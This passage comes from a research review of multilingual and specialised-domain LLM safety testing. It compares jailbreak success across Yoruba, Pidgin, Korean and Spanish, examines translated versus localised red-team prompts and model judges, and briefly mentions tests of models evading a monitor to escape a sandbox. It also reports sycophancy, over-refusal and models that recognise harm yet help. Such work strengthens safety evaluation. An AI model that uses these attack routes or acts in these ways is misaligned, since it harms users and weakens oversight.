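| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Yoruba | Attack success, Pidgin | Understood, Yoruba | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% | 55% |
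| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% | 87% |

Qwen had the lowest attack success rate of any model in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1%. In Pidgin, which shares many words with English, it understood 87% of the prompts, and its attack success rate was more than twice as high as in English. Gemini's low attack success rate in Yoruba is much better evidence of safety, because Gemini understood 92% of the prompts and refused 55%.

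Attack success rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but only two in Yoruba, although the paper says it rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. Three of the four models whose attack success fell in Yoruba understood less than a third of the prompts.

A low rate of this kind could disappear as the model improves. Roughly,

attack success rate = share of prompts understood × attack success rate among understood prompts.

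If a model understands 8% of prompts in a language and responds unsafely to half of those, its attack success rate is 4%. If the next version understands 80% and still responds unsafely to half of those, the rate rises to 40%. The developer might suspect a problem with the new version's safety training, although the old version wasn't safe in that language either.

The equation is only approximate, because a response can be harmful even if the model hasn't understood the prompt. In Yoruba, 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were harmful, but it understood only 8% of the prompts. It sometimes repeated prompts word for word, which could be harmful if the prompt contained abuse.

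The comprehension scores also have problems. Annotators scored GPT-4o mini as understanding only 50% of the English prompts, a smaller share than in Yoruba. It refused 47% of the English prompts, so the annotators may have counted many refusals as failures to understand. If they did, the higher Yoruba score is little evidence that the model understands Yoruba better, but its attack success rates of 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba would be unaffected.

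This also helps explain why two studies disagree about Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues translated the model's Yoruba responses into English, labeled them with an automated classifier, and reported that it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts. Anyanwu and colleagues used different prompts and had native speakers label the responses. They found only 11% harmful, although the model refused none of the prompts. Both groups found that the model did not reliably refuse harmful prompts in Yoruba. That does not necessarily make it dangerous to Yoruba speakers, and the native speakers' labels are better evidence of whether it is.

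Incomprehension is probably a smaller problem for the leading models. Even the Grok models that Zhang and colleagues checked showed little sign of it in MultiJail's low-resource languages. It could still matter in languages with much less text than Swahili or Bengali.

### Testing only prompts that were safe in English

Migone's rates exclude any prompt that a model answered unsafely in English. This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains by translating a request the model has refused, but it means that random variation alone can create an apparent gap between English and other languages.

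Suppose a model gives an unsafe response to any prompt 20% of the time, whatever the language. An evaluator tries 100 prompts in English, gets 80 safe responses, and translates those 80 prompts into Swahili. About 16 of them, or 20%, will draw an unsafe response. The English rate for the same 80 prompts is 0%, but only because the evaluator selected prompts that had drawn safe responses. Trying the 80 prompts in English again would also produce about 16 unsafe responses.

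Real prompts differ in how often they fail. Let p be a prompt's chance of drawing an unsafe response, and suppose that it is the same in both languages. The expected rate after selection is then

average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p) = p̄ − (variance of p)/(1 − p̄),

where p̄ is the average of p. If half the prompts never fail and half fail 40% of the time, p̄ is still 20%, the variance is 0.04, and the apparent gap is 15 points.

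Since the variance can't be negative, random variation can't produce an apparent gap larger than p̄, the model's ordinary failure rate in English. For a model that fails on 5% of English prompts, that is at most 5 points, far less than Migone's lowest figure of 21.9%. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain most of Migone's result unless the models also failed often in English. Running the selected prompts in English again would show how much it contributes.

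Selecting prompts that were safe in English also hides failures that occur only in English, so this measure can never show that a model is safer in another language. The Grok configurations without reasoning failed on 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones. If those failures were independent, 18.8% of the prompts that were safe in English would fail in Bengali. Bengali would then look like an effective way around the safeguards, even though the configurations failed less often in Bengali. The same model could therefore have both the reversals that Zhang and colleagues found and the gaps that Migone found.

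Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Migone applied three versions of the selection to the same responses. All three were meant to estimate the same quantity, but nine of the ten models changed rank.

An invented example shows how the choice of prompts can change which model looks safer. In English, model A fails on the 30 hardest of 100 prompts. In Swahili, it fails on the same 30 and seven more. Model B fails on none in English and on 20 in Swahili, 15 of which are among the 30 hardest. If the evaluator scores each model in Swahili only on the prompts it answered safely in English, A fails on 7 of 70 (10%) and B on 20 of 100 (20%), so A looks safer. If the evaluator uses only the 70 prompts that both models answered safely in English, A still fails on 10% but B fails on 5 of 70 (7%), so B looks safer. On all 100 prompts, A fails on 37% in Swahili and B on 20%.

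Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing four counts for each model and language: prompts answered safely in both languages, unsafely only in English, unsafely only in the other language, and unsafely in both. Readers could then calculate both the ordinary gap between the languages and the rate of unsafe answers in the other language among prompts answered safely in English.

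## Is a translated English test enough?

Most multilingual safety tests begin as lists of English prompts, which people or programs then translate. Translation is the cheapest way to add a language, and the results are easy to compare because every language gets the same requests. But a question about an American bank keeps its American setting when translated, so the test can miss local harms. An attack carefully worded in English may also work less well in Korean, which can make a model look safer in Korean than it is.

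### Changing the language and the setting separately

Lee and colleagues built ROK-FORTRESS (ROK stands for Republic of Korea) to measure the effects of language and setting separately. Their MultiJail results showed almost no language gap in most newer models, but those results came from translated prompts, so they can't show the effect of setting.

The benchmark has 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. An earlier English benchmark supplied 739, and red-teamers wrote the other 496 in English, so every Korean prompt began as an English one. The prompts for 565 tasks mention no particular country, so they need only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 mention American people, places or institutions. Native Korean speakers translated these and replaced the American references with comparable Korean ones, so each of these tasks has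 four versions.

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original prompt | Only the setting changes |
| Korean | Only the language changes | Both change |

An ordinary translated test uses only the left-hand column. An evaluator who compared the original with the fully localised prompt would see a combined effect but couldn't tell how much came from the language. Testing all four versions separates the two effects, but it requires putting 3,810 harmful prompts to each model.

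The score also differs from an attack success rate. Each task comes with about six yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains a particular harmful item, and each question has a weight from 1 to 3 for severity. A safe refusal scores zero. Otherwise,

task score = 100 × (total weight of the harmful items in the response) ÷ (total weight of all the items).

Suppose a task has three questions, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A response that contains only the most serious item scores 50, and one that contains only the least serious scores about 17. An attack success rate would usually count both as one success. But the weights compare harms only within a task. Full compliance scores 100 whether every question in the task has a weight of 3 or a weight of 1, so a model's average score doesn't give extra importance to the most dangerous tasks.

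Across 14 models, harm scores fell by about 10 points when the language changed to Korean and by about 4 points when the setting changed to Korea. Lee and colleagues had expected Korean settings to get past safeguards developed mainly around Western examples. The 10-point drop comes from tasks that mention no country and the 4-point drop from tasks that do, so their ratio is only a rough guide to which change matters more. On the tasks without a country, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean, and Mistral Large 3 fell by 28 points. Changing only the setting of the English prompts lowered the scores of all 14 models, and K-EXAONE, a Korean model, had the largest drop, at 12 points.

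If the two effects were always additive, an evaluator could measure each one separately and predict the result for fully localised prompts. The data for most of the models are compatible with that. But for K-EXAONE and another Korean model, Kanana 2, translation lowered the score by 7 to 8 points more in an American setting than in a Korean one. A test that only translated the American prompts would overstate how much safer these two models are in Korean.

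Some of the apparent safety in Korean is over-refusal. Models refused harmful prompts about 7 points more often in Korean than in English, and some refused up to twice as many harmless prompts. Refusals don't explain the whole difference, because 12 of the 14 models still had lower harm scores in Korean when Lee and colleagues left refusals out. Human labels on a subset of 97 tasks also showed lower harm scores in Korean for all five models checked, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

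### When plain requests replace elaborate attacks

The lower scores in Korean may partly reflect attacks that lost force in translation, since the red-teamers had refined their wording on American models.

The plain versions of the prompts, which Lee and colleagues translated and localised in the same way, test this explanation. Models complied with 9.6% of them on average, and the average difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points. Differences between the two groups largely offset each other in that average, as closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean and open models 6.0 points more often. With the elaborate prompts, harm scores were lower in Korean for both groups, by 4.0 points for closed models and 13.7 for open ones.

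Lee and colleagues infer that closed models are more cautious in Korean however the request is worded, whereas open models looked safer in Korean mainly because the attacks were less effective after translation. The open models' responses to plain requests suggest they were less safe in Korean, but an evaluator who used only the translated attacks would have concluded that they were much safer.

The first set of figures measures how often models complied and the second measures how harmful their responses were, so the change of direction for open models is better evidence than the exact sizes of the differences. A more direct test would have Korean red-teamers write attacks in Korean and refine them on the same models. If those attacks worked about as well in Korean as the American ones do in English, wording lost in translation would be the likely explanation.

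Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in Spanish in *Same Model, Different Weakness*. They had native speakers translate 363 English attack scenarios into Mexican Spanish, then tested both versions on four models, with and without images. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses. The attack success rate, counting any response that a rater considered at least mildly harmful, was 27.8% in English and 22.6% in Spanish. The largest drop was for prompts that relied on role-play, whose odds of success were 55% lower in Spanish. But when the harmful content was in an image, the odds were 58% higher in Spanish.

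Ford and colleagues think this shows that safety training has different effects on how models handle language and images, because they argue that a general cultural mismatch would have weakened every kind of attack. But a loss of force in translation would mainly weaken attacks that depend on wording, since pictures don't need translating. The text results therefore also fit Lee and colleagues' explanation, although it doesn't account for the increase with harmful images. Different people rated the two languages, which may also have affected the results.

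Even so, translating the test changed which model ranked as most vulnerable. In English it was Pixtral Large, with an attack success rate of 50.5% against 31.2% for Qwen Omni. In Spanish it was Qwen Omni, at 35.6% against 32.0% for Pixtral Large.

### Judges chosen for English

An evaluator who picks a model judge because it agrees with people about English responses has sampled the judge's accuracy in only one language. Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters using the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of items the judge labels harmful that people also label harmful. Recall is the share of items people label harmful that the judge catches. Then

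F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a judge needs both high precision and high recall to score well. A judge that labelled everything harmful would have perfect recall but poor precision.

Two people labelled 1,489 items. Lee and colleagues then compared 2,024 panels of three model judges that decided by majority vote. The panel that did best on the original English prompts had an F1 of 0.882 on them, but only 0.754 on the fully localised Korean ones. If the panel raised as many false alarms as it missed harmful items, it missed about 12 of every 100 harmful items in English and about 25 in Korean.

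A panel of GPT-5.2 and two Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open, scored 0.855 on the localised Korean responses, so they were not impossible to judge. Part of the English panel's fall probably comes from how it was selected. The panel that scores best out of 2,024 on a few hundred items has usually benefited from some luck, and would probably do slightly worse on new English items too. For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues used a panel that was not the best on any version but scored at least 0.783 on all four.

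A low F1 doesn't show whether the measured harm rate is too high or too low. If the judge's misses and false alarms are equally common, they cancel out, and the average can be right even though many individual labels are wrong. If the judge mainly misses harm, the model will look safer in that language than it is.

Moderation systems, which label harmful messages, have similar trouble. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compared five open systems with individual native speakers in 11 languages, and the systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters.

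### What human reviewers caught

In 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led the largest official attempt to check translated tests by hand, working with public bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants translated English test sets into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and gave these to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A model judge and human reviewers both assessed the responses (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

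The reviewers disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of digital text, so the problem is not limited to low-resource languages. The share of acceptable responses in every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English figure, so the judge's error rate in Japanese, by the reviewers' standard, was about as large as the differences from English that the exercise was trying to measure.

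The reviewers most often objected to responses that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model listed legal considerations and practical requirements for the sample. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail and tone seemed to encourage the test. An evaluator who relied on the judge would have counted this response as safe.

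Reviewers also found prompts that no longer tested what their writers intended. The Cantonese translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but the reviewers assessed responses as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so even a perfect translation would have had the same fault. In other languages, translated prompts still contained English names, a mix of languages that a local user might not write.

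English did not always score best. On privacy, it trailed the best language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. These comparisons come from a single run, and most languages had only a few reviewers. In the network's next exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), participants used two judges instead of one and translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task.

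Local reviewers can correct labels and reject faulty prompts, but they are still looking at the harms on the English list. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya's team annotated the Kiswahili responses but did not choose the models or define the measures.

### Do localised prompts find more failures?

Several studies have found the opposite of ROK-FORTRESS. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) separates the structure of an attack from its cultural content, so that a program can rebuild the attack around local laws and customs. Its Korean test set revealed more failures than direct translation did. A follow-up, *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, compared translated and adapted versions of the same starting prompts in Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer on four small open models. The adapted prompts had a higher attack success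 rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 points.

*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. The attack success rate rose from 29.4% with the original English prompts to 38.2% with Korean prompts adapted to local culture, but those prompts differed in both language and content. On one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, the rate was 37.4% with translated Korean prompts and 40.1% with adapted ones. This 2.7-point difference is weak evidence that adaptation matters, because it comes from a single model and the judge agreed with people on 81.3% of a sample of responses.

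The conflict with ROK-FORTRESS may come from what each team changed. Lee and colleagues replaced American references with Korean ones while keeping the harmful intent fixed. *CAGE* reconstructs the scenario, which may produce a more realistic threat but may also strengthen the attack in ways unrelated to culture. Rebuilding the English prompts in the same way, with American content, would show how much of the increase comes from rewriting alone. Model choice might also matter, since the follow-up used only small models. But it can't fully explain the conflict, because Korean settings lowered the English-language scores of every model in ROK-FORTRESS, open or closed.

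Neuwinger and colleagues tried localisation on a much larger scale. For each of the 59 non-English languages in their study, a model compiled a card of local groups, organisations, events and institutions. The researchers then inserted suitable names from the card into the translated templates, sometimes rephrasing the surrounding text. The localised prompts had a lower attack success rate than the translated ones for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. On HarmBench, the rate fell from 5.3% to 2.6% for Llama-3.3-70B but rose from 10.1% to 12.2% for Apertus-8B.

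Local and generic names worked about equally often when the wording around them stayed the same. Much of the difference may therefore come from rephrasing, which also seems to have weakened the attacks in ROK-FORTRESS.

The two kinds of name did not cause the same failures, however. Of the requests that succeeded with either kind, only 40 to 45% succeeded with both, and around 45% of the rest succeeded only with local names. A test with generic names would therefore have missed roughly 25 of every 100 requests that succeeded in at least one version. This is probably the best argument for localised prompts, since they can reveal new failures without raising the failure rate. But some of the 25 might have appeared with any second set of names. Neuwinger and colleagues found that trying only one set of words per template missed about half of the templates that could draw an unsafe response.

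*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) shows how local content and language can have separate effects. Abdullahi and colleagues started with English queries by experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. Models turned these queries into safety rules and conversations that followed or broke those rules. Google Translate then translated both into ten African languages, though the quality differed greatly between Hausa and Swahili. Abdullahi and colleagues tested whether 15 models could identify the violations. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

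| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Fourteen of the 15 models, all except PolyGuard, did worse when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues call this condition "full localization", but the English version also deals with African situations. The three strongest models in the table handled those situations very well in English, so their decline is more likely due to the language itself or translation errors than to unfamiliar content. Some of the rules were translated badly. In Igbo, only 98 of the 388 test items passed the quality filter, and Tumbuka did so poorly that Abdullahi and colleagues dropped it.

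The English scores may overstate the models' ability, because other models wrote the violations on purpose and may have made them obvious. The results are still a reason to be careful about calling a test "localised", since local experts chose UbuntuGuard's subjects but no local speaker wrote its Igbo or Swahili conversations.

### Cost and comparability

The choice between translated, localised and natively written prompts is partly a choice about which comparisons an evaluator wants to make.

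| Prompts | Main cost | What the results can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | Translating and checking | The same request across languages, although attacks may lose force |
| Localised | Finding and checking local equivalents | Closely matched requests, although their severity may change |
| Natively written | Local writers and reviewers | Different models in one language, but not one language with another |

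Careful localisation is slow. For one pair of languages, Lee and colleagues' translators identified each American reference, translated the prompt, found a Korean equivalent and translated the result back into English as a check. Other reviewers then went over the work. Neuwinger and colleagues' automated method produced more than 200,000 prompts in 60 languages. It used templates, partly because models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Safety experts who reviewed a sample in 11 languages found the prompts natural. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so a test that used the prompts labelled harmless to measure over-refusal would probably count some reasonable refusals as mistakes. Neuwinger and colleagues also warn that a local name, such as that of an extremist group, can make a request more serious than the English original.

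Localising an English test only partly adapts it to another culture. Kim, An and colleagues found that just 8 to 10% of the items in the benchmark they adapted had cultural content to replace. The rest were generic requests, so they only translated them. They therefore built a second set from subjects that Koreans discuss, using online communities and a list of 98 social issues. One of its questions led a model to produce the false claim that North Korea was involved in the May 18 Democratic Uprising of 1980. An American team probably wouldn't think to test for that, however well it translated its own prompts.

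The Korea-specific questions have no English counterparts. Nine of the 12 models had a lower attack success rate on them than on the adapted English set, but the two sets differ in their subjects, images and wording, so this doesn't mean that local harms are less of a problem. Kim, An and colleagues warn against treating the gap as an effect of culture. They can still use the Korea-specific set to compare models with each other, and it ranked them differently. GPT-5 nano had the lowest rate on the adapted set and HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest on the Korea-specific one, although HyperCLOVA refused 51% of the prompts there.

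Evaluators could make the results somewhat more comparable by translating in both directions. Let g be the true gap between Korean and English, and let t be the number of points an attack loses in translation. Attacks written in English and translated into Korean show a gap of g − t. Attacks written in Korean and translated into English show a gap of g + t, because the English version now suffers the loss. The average of the two results is g, and half their difference is t. If the first test gave −10 points and the second +4, the true gap would be −3 and attacks would lose 7 points in translation.

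This assumes that translation does equal damage in both directions and that the two groups of writers are equally skilled and had equal time to refine their attacks. ROK-FORTRESS provides only the first half of such a comparison, since all its prompts were first written in English.

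## Do tests on common harms predict behaviour in specialised domains?

A safety test can leave out whole subjects even in English. Almost anyone can write a prompt asking for hate speech, but writing a realistic prompt about pharmacology or audit fraud takes an expert. Studies comparing subjects suggest that a model's results in one subject predict fairly well how it will rank against other models in another, but predict poorly how often it will fail there.

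### How a domain becomes thinly tested

Expert time is expensive. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had doctoral students rate model responses to 173 dangerous scientific questions. Each question took an average of 1.47 hours, plus 0.62 hours for every round of review. At that rate, rating all 2,400 dangerous questions in the benchmark once would take about 3,500 hours, before any review. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) spent more than $18,000 on expert annotation to produce 2,635 harmful prompts in finance, law and medicine.

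Some material is also too sensitive to release publicly. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) share the prompts about scientific misuse in *SoSBENCH* only with verified researchers, because the prompts could help someone cause harm.

Experts may not agree on the right answer either. When Li and colleagues' raters gave each response a single score for harmfulness, their agreement was 0.568, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.811 when they rated how usable the instructions were, and 0.768 when they rated how much danger the response added beyond what was already public.

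Hui and colleagues kept only prompts that three experts all judged harmful. From 1,000 candidates in each field, they kept 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes contested cases along with bad prompts. If models fail most often on contested cases, ρ in Meng's identity will be negative and the test will make the models look safer than they are.

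### Two maps of what benchmarks cover

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists abilities and tendencies that developers should assess in their most powerful models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the items on that list. It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research ability, only 31 about offensive hacking, and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

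The questions came from six benchmarks:

- MMLU, with 115,700 exam-style questions
- BBQ, with 58,492 on social bias
- CommonsenseQA, with 10,962
- BIG-Bench Hard, with 6,511 difficult reasoning questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 written by experts
- TruthfulQA, with 790 on common falsehoods

Nobody designed these benchmarks to measure whether a model could copy itself, so the zeros are unsurprising. Prandi and colleagues chose mainly from benchmarks that five large developers had reported using. They listed SecureBio among these, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both used, but did not analyse it. The count shows that popular general benchmarks can't support a claim about dangerous abilities, though developers may still test for those abilities in other ways.

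Developers and outside groups do run dedicated tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists several that OpenAI ran on GPT-5, including long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat and problems in virology experiments. At least two of the three missing abilities now have tests too. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), models tried to invent a training method. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers tests of whether models told to escape a simulated sandbox could evade a monitor.

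Datasets built for safety testing also differ in what they cover. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company GretelAI. The researchers converted each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, reduced these to a position on a two-dimensional map, and used an algorithm to group nearby prompts, which produced six clusters. GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm, so a developer who used only one of these two datasets might learn little about how a model handles the other's main subject.

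But those two datasets also have the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three, so the clusters may partly reflect length and style.

### Dangerous questions in the sciences

SoSBench tests whether models behave worse in areas that few safety tests cover, which maps of coverage can't show. It has 3,000 prompts, 500 in each of six sciences. Jiang and colleagues took the names of hazardous substances and other terms from regulations and medical classifications, then had a language model write harmful requests around them. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the 26 general-purpose models tested. If a model displays its reasoning, unsafe material in that reasoning also counts as a failure.

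| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Medicine | Pharmacology | Physics | Psychology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 5.6% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6% | 12.8% | 25.6% | 28.8% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 34.2% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 29.4% | 43.0% |
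| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 41.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.8% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 51.6% | 44.6% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 96.4% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 84.9% |

Jiang and colleagues contrast GPT-4.1's 50.3% on SoSBench with its rate on the general harmful requests in AdvBench, which can be as low as zero. Llama Guard judged the AdvBench responses and GPT-5 judged the SoSBench ones. Using different judges probably explains little of the difference, because the two were about equally accurate on responses that people had labelled (84.9% and 85.2%).

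The choice of prompts is a bigger problem for the comparison. Jiang and colleagues kept only prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of three small models, which raises the rates. They also told the model writing the prompts to make them look innocent to non-experts. The jump from zero to 50.3% therefore combines the effects of specialised subjects and less alarming wording. Testing the same subjects with blunt requests would help separate the two.

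Comparing the sciences with one another is fairer, because all six sets of prompts went through the same process. Pharmacology had the highest failure rate for 24 of the 26 models. The average rate was 46% in biology and 68% in pharmacology, but the models' rates in the two fields had a correlation of 0.90. A biology test would therefore have ranked the models almost correctly for pharmacology but badly underestimated how often they failed. The ranking result is consistent with the single safety factor found by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-5's rate was almost four times as high in pharmacology as in biology. Some of that difference may be deliberate, since a developer might reasonably be stricter about pathogens than about controlled drugs.

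As of June 2026, Jiang and colleagues' results page listed no models released that year. SciHazard includes results for several 2026 models. It has 2,400 dangerous questions in 12 disciplines and 600 harmless ones that use the same alarming vocabulary for purposes such as detection or emergency response. The table gives refusal rates for both sets. The last column shows how usable the instructions were when a model didn't refuse a dangerous question, on a scale from 1 to 4.

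| Model | Refused dangerous questions | Refused harmless questions | Usability of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 3.23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.4% | 18.3% | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 1.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 22.8% | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.46 |

Measured by refusals alone, o3 looks much safer than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's answers were the least usable of any standard model's, perhaps because it often gave general information instead of refusing. Because o3 answered fewer than a fifth of the questions, the usability averages cover different questions for each model and don't show how the two would compare on the same question.

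Li and colleagues combine these measures into one score:

harm score = H × R × (E + N) ÷ 8.

H is the question's severity, from 1 to 5. R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. E is the usability of the answer and N is how much danger it adds to public knowledge, each from 1 to 4. A useless answer to a question of severity 4 still scores 4 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1, while a refusal scores 0. The minimum score for answering accounts for roughly 70% of GPT-5.4's total, so its score of 1.44, compared with 0.60 for o3, is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is more dangerous. The printed scores also don't quite fit the formula. GPT-5.4's average ratings allow at most 1.76 per answered question, even if every question had the maximum severity, but the paper gives 1.78.

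### Medicine, law and finance

TRIDENT's prompts are requests for help breaking the professional codes of American doctors and lawyers or of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. One is a request for advice on how to present only the profitable years in a performance report. Hui and colleagues tested 19 models and had two model judges score the responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well in all three fields. Several models trained specifically for law or finance did worst, and some treated unethical requests as ordinary client questions.

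SoSBench found similar results, with attack success rates from 59.3% to 91.5% across six specialist science models. Many of the specialist models in both studies are small and had little safety training, so these results don't show that expertise itself makes a model less safe. However, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further training can weaken refusals even when the new material is harmless. A hospital that adapts a general model this way therefore can't rely on the original model's safety score.

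More recent evidence on professional advice is harder to interpret. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined or failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialised advice. Llama Guard's category of the same name covers any response containing specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so by that definition a correct answer about a tenant's rights would count as a failure. Evaluators need to decide which advice is unsafe before they can tell whether 47% is too low.

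Developers do publish some tests in these areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on HealthBench, a health benchmark, and on simulated conversations about mental health. These results are more relevant to a medical product than a refusal rate on bomb-making requests, but they don't cover law or finance.

### Harms that refusal tests cannot show

Suppose a child asks a chatbot for help with homework and mentions being hurt by an adult at home. The chatbot helps with the homework and ignores the rest. Its reply contains nothing prohibited, so it would pass a standard safety test. Refusing to talk to the child would probably be worse.

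In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) checked whether 17 safety taxonomies, the lists of categories that classifiers and benchmarks use, cover a user who reveals that another person is harming them. They could code the definitions of 144 of the 174 categories. Of these, 104 describe what a model produces, 25 describe what the user intends and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers such a disclosure. The taxonomies mention child abuse repeatedly, but as content a model must not produce or a crime it must not assist.

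They then wrote five short conversations based on research into how children disclose abuse, and tried them on six consumer chatbots in August 2026. Guidance on interviewing children recommends asking an open question that doesn't suggest an answer, but none of the 30 responses included one. All six chatbots recognised the harm when the child described abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but did much worse when the child mentioned their own situation in passing.

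The test was small, and Egal and Taskin rated the responses themselves. They initially disagreed about all six responses to the conversation about the friend, though they agreed on the other 24. The audit of categories is stronger evidence than the chatbot results because anyone can check the published definitions. But adding a category wouldn't settle what a chatbot should do. Telling a parent could put the child in danger if that parent is the abuser, and a sensitive detector would flag many ordinary complaints about being shouted at.

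Refusal tests can also miss sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A user who says a dangerous drug is harmless may not be asking for anything the model could refuse. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models on 33 topics in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one response that agreed with the user and one that didn't, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to them, averaged over the length of each response.

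Models preferred the agreeing response 20.5% to 37.3% of the time in high-resource languages, and 35.2% to 57.2% of the time in five languages, including Khmer and Lao, almost absent from instruction training. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as for neutral ones. For Mistral 7B, it was 28.8 percentage points on dangerous topics and 29.0 on neutral ones.

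A model that couldn't read either response would choose the agreeing one about half the time, so part of this increase may come from poor comprehension. Guessing can't explain why several models chose it more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in some of these languages, although the agreeing responses might have used more predictable wording. The models had at most 24 billion parameters and chose between supplied responses instead of writing their own. The study is therefore better evidence that this harm is worth testing for than of how often leading models would endorse a dangerous belief in Khmer.

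### Missing the danger or complying anyway

Failures in specialised subjects have the same two possible explanations as failures in low-resource languages: the model may miss the danger, or may help despite recognising it. If it recognises the danger in a share r of dangerous requests, then

attack success rate = (1 − r) × rate when it misses the danger + r × rate when it recognises it.

A model that complies with 40% of dangerous requests might miss the danger in those requests, or it might recognise the danger in every request and still comply with 40% of them. More expert knowledge might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

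*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) compared five open models' knowledge of a harm with their willingness to help commit it. Each of 140 scenarios had one prompt asking the model to analyse the harm and another asking for help committing it. The table shows how often the models gave substantive help. The last column gives the share of model-scenario pairs in which the model identified the harm well in its analysis but still helped commit it when asked.

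| Domain | Gave harmful help | Identified the harm but also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
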